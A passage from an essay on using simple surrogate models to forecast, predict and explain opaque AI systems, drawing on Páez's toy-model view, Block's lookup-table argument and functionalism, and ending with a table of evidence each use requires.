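In 2024, the philosopher Andrés Páez defended simple surrogates, such as short lists of rules and small decision trees, by comparing them to the toy models that scientists use. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, two kinds of agent live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Even mild preferences can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. The model resembles no real city, but people can learn from it how segregation might arise. In Páez's view, a toy surrogate can likewise help non-specialists understand which features most affect an opaque model's output,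 and how, even if the surrogate doesn't match the model closely.

However, Schelling knew what he had left out, because he chose it. A fitting algorithm determines what a small decision tree leaves out, and the tree's users may never find out. The tree could also use the wrong features. If a bank's model rejects applicants because of their postcode, and people in those postcodes tend to have low incomes, a tree based on income might match most of the model's decisions. An applicant who relied on the tree might get a better-paid job and still be rejected.

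Even a simple surrogate has to be right about whatever it is meant to explain. If a decision tree imitates the model a bank uses to decide applications, somebody can test the tree by changing the income on an application, keeping the postcode the same, and checking whether the bank's model responds as the tree predicts. A tree that passes tests like this can support a general statement such as "income matters more than age". Rudin's objection still applies when a particular applicant wants to know why the bank rejected them, because the tree may be wrong about that case.

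### Mental properties

Even identical behaviour in every possible test might not show that two systems have the same mental properties. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and replies with its next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, since it only looks up answers that intelligent programmers wrote. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

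Nobody could build this machine. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts just 100 tokens long, and even if only a tiny fraction of them were sensible, there would be far too many to store. Block thought this didn't matter, because his argument was about what intelligence is and required only that the machine be possible in principle. Some critics reply that our intuitions about such an extreme case are unreliable.

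Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, can accept Block's conclusion. They take the belief that it is raining to be a state that typically results from seeing rain and combines with other beliefs and desires to affect many kinds of behaviour. Someone with this belief who wants to stay dry will take an umbrella and also advise a friend to take one. The lookup table has no state that plays this role, because each answer is a separate entry that could be changed without affecting the others. Block's argument therefore refutes the view that intelligence consists only in behaviour, but not the view that it depends on the causal organisation behind the behaviour.

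If functionalists are right, an exact copy of an AI system has the same kinds of mental states as the original, provided the original has any. A surrogate that matches only the original's outputs might not have them. To find out whether it does, testers would need to know which causal roles matter and whether both systems contain states that play them.

A lookup table can't cover every possible conversation, but a developer could easily make one containing the target's responses to 3,000 published test prompts. It would agree with the target on the whole test and have no answer to any other prompt. Testers can prevent this by using prompts that the surrogate's developers haven't seen. High agreement on those shows that the surrogate has learned something general.

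### What each use requires

The table gives the main requirements for four common uses of a surrogate.

| Use of the surrogate | What has to match the target | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate forecasting | How often a behaviour occurs across the expected inputs; errors on single cases may cancel out | Earlier forecasts that proved accurate under similar conditions |
| Case-by-case prediction | Responses to individual inputs, including any rare ones that matter | Agreement on new inputs from the expected use, and on a separate collection of known failures |
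| Explanation | The features or internal steps that the explanation mentions | Changes to the inputs have the same effect on both systems; claims about internal steps also need changes to internal values |
| Prediction after modification | The way the system reacts to the planned change | The same change made to a copy of the target or, failing that, accurate predictions of earlier changes |
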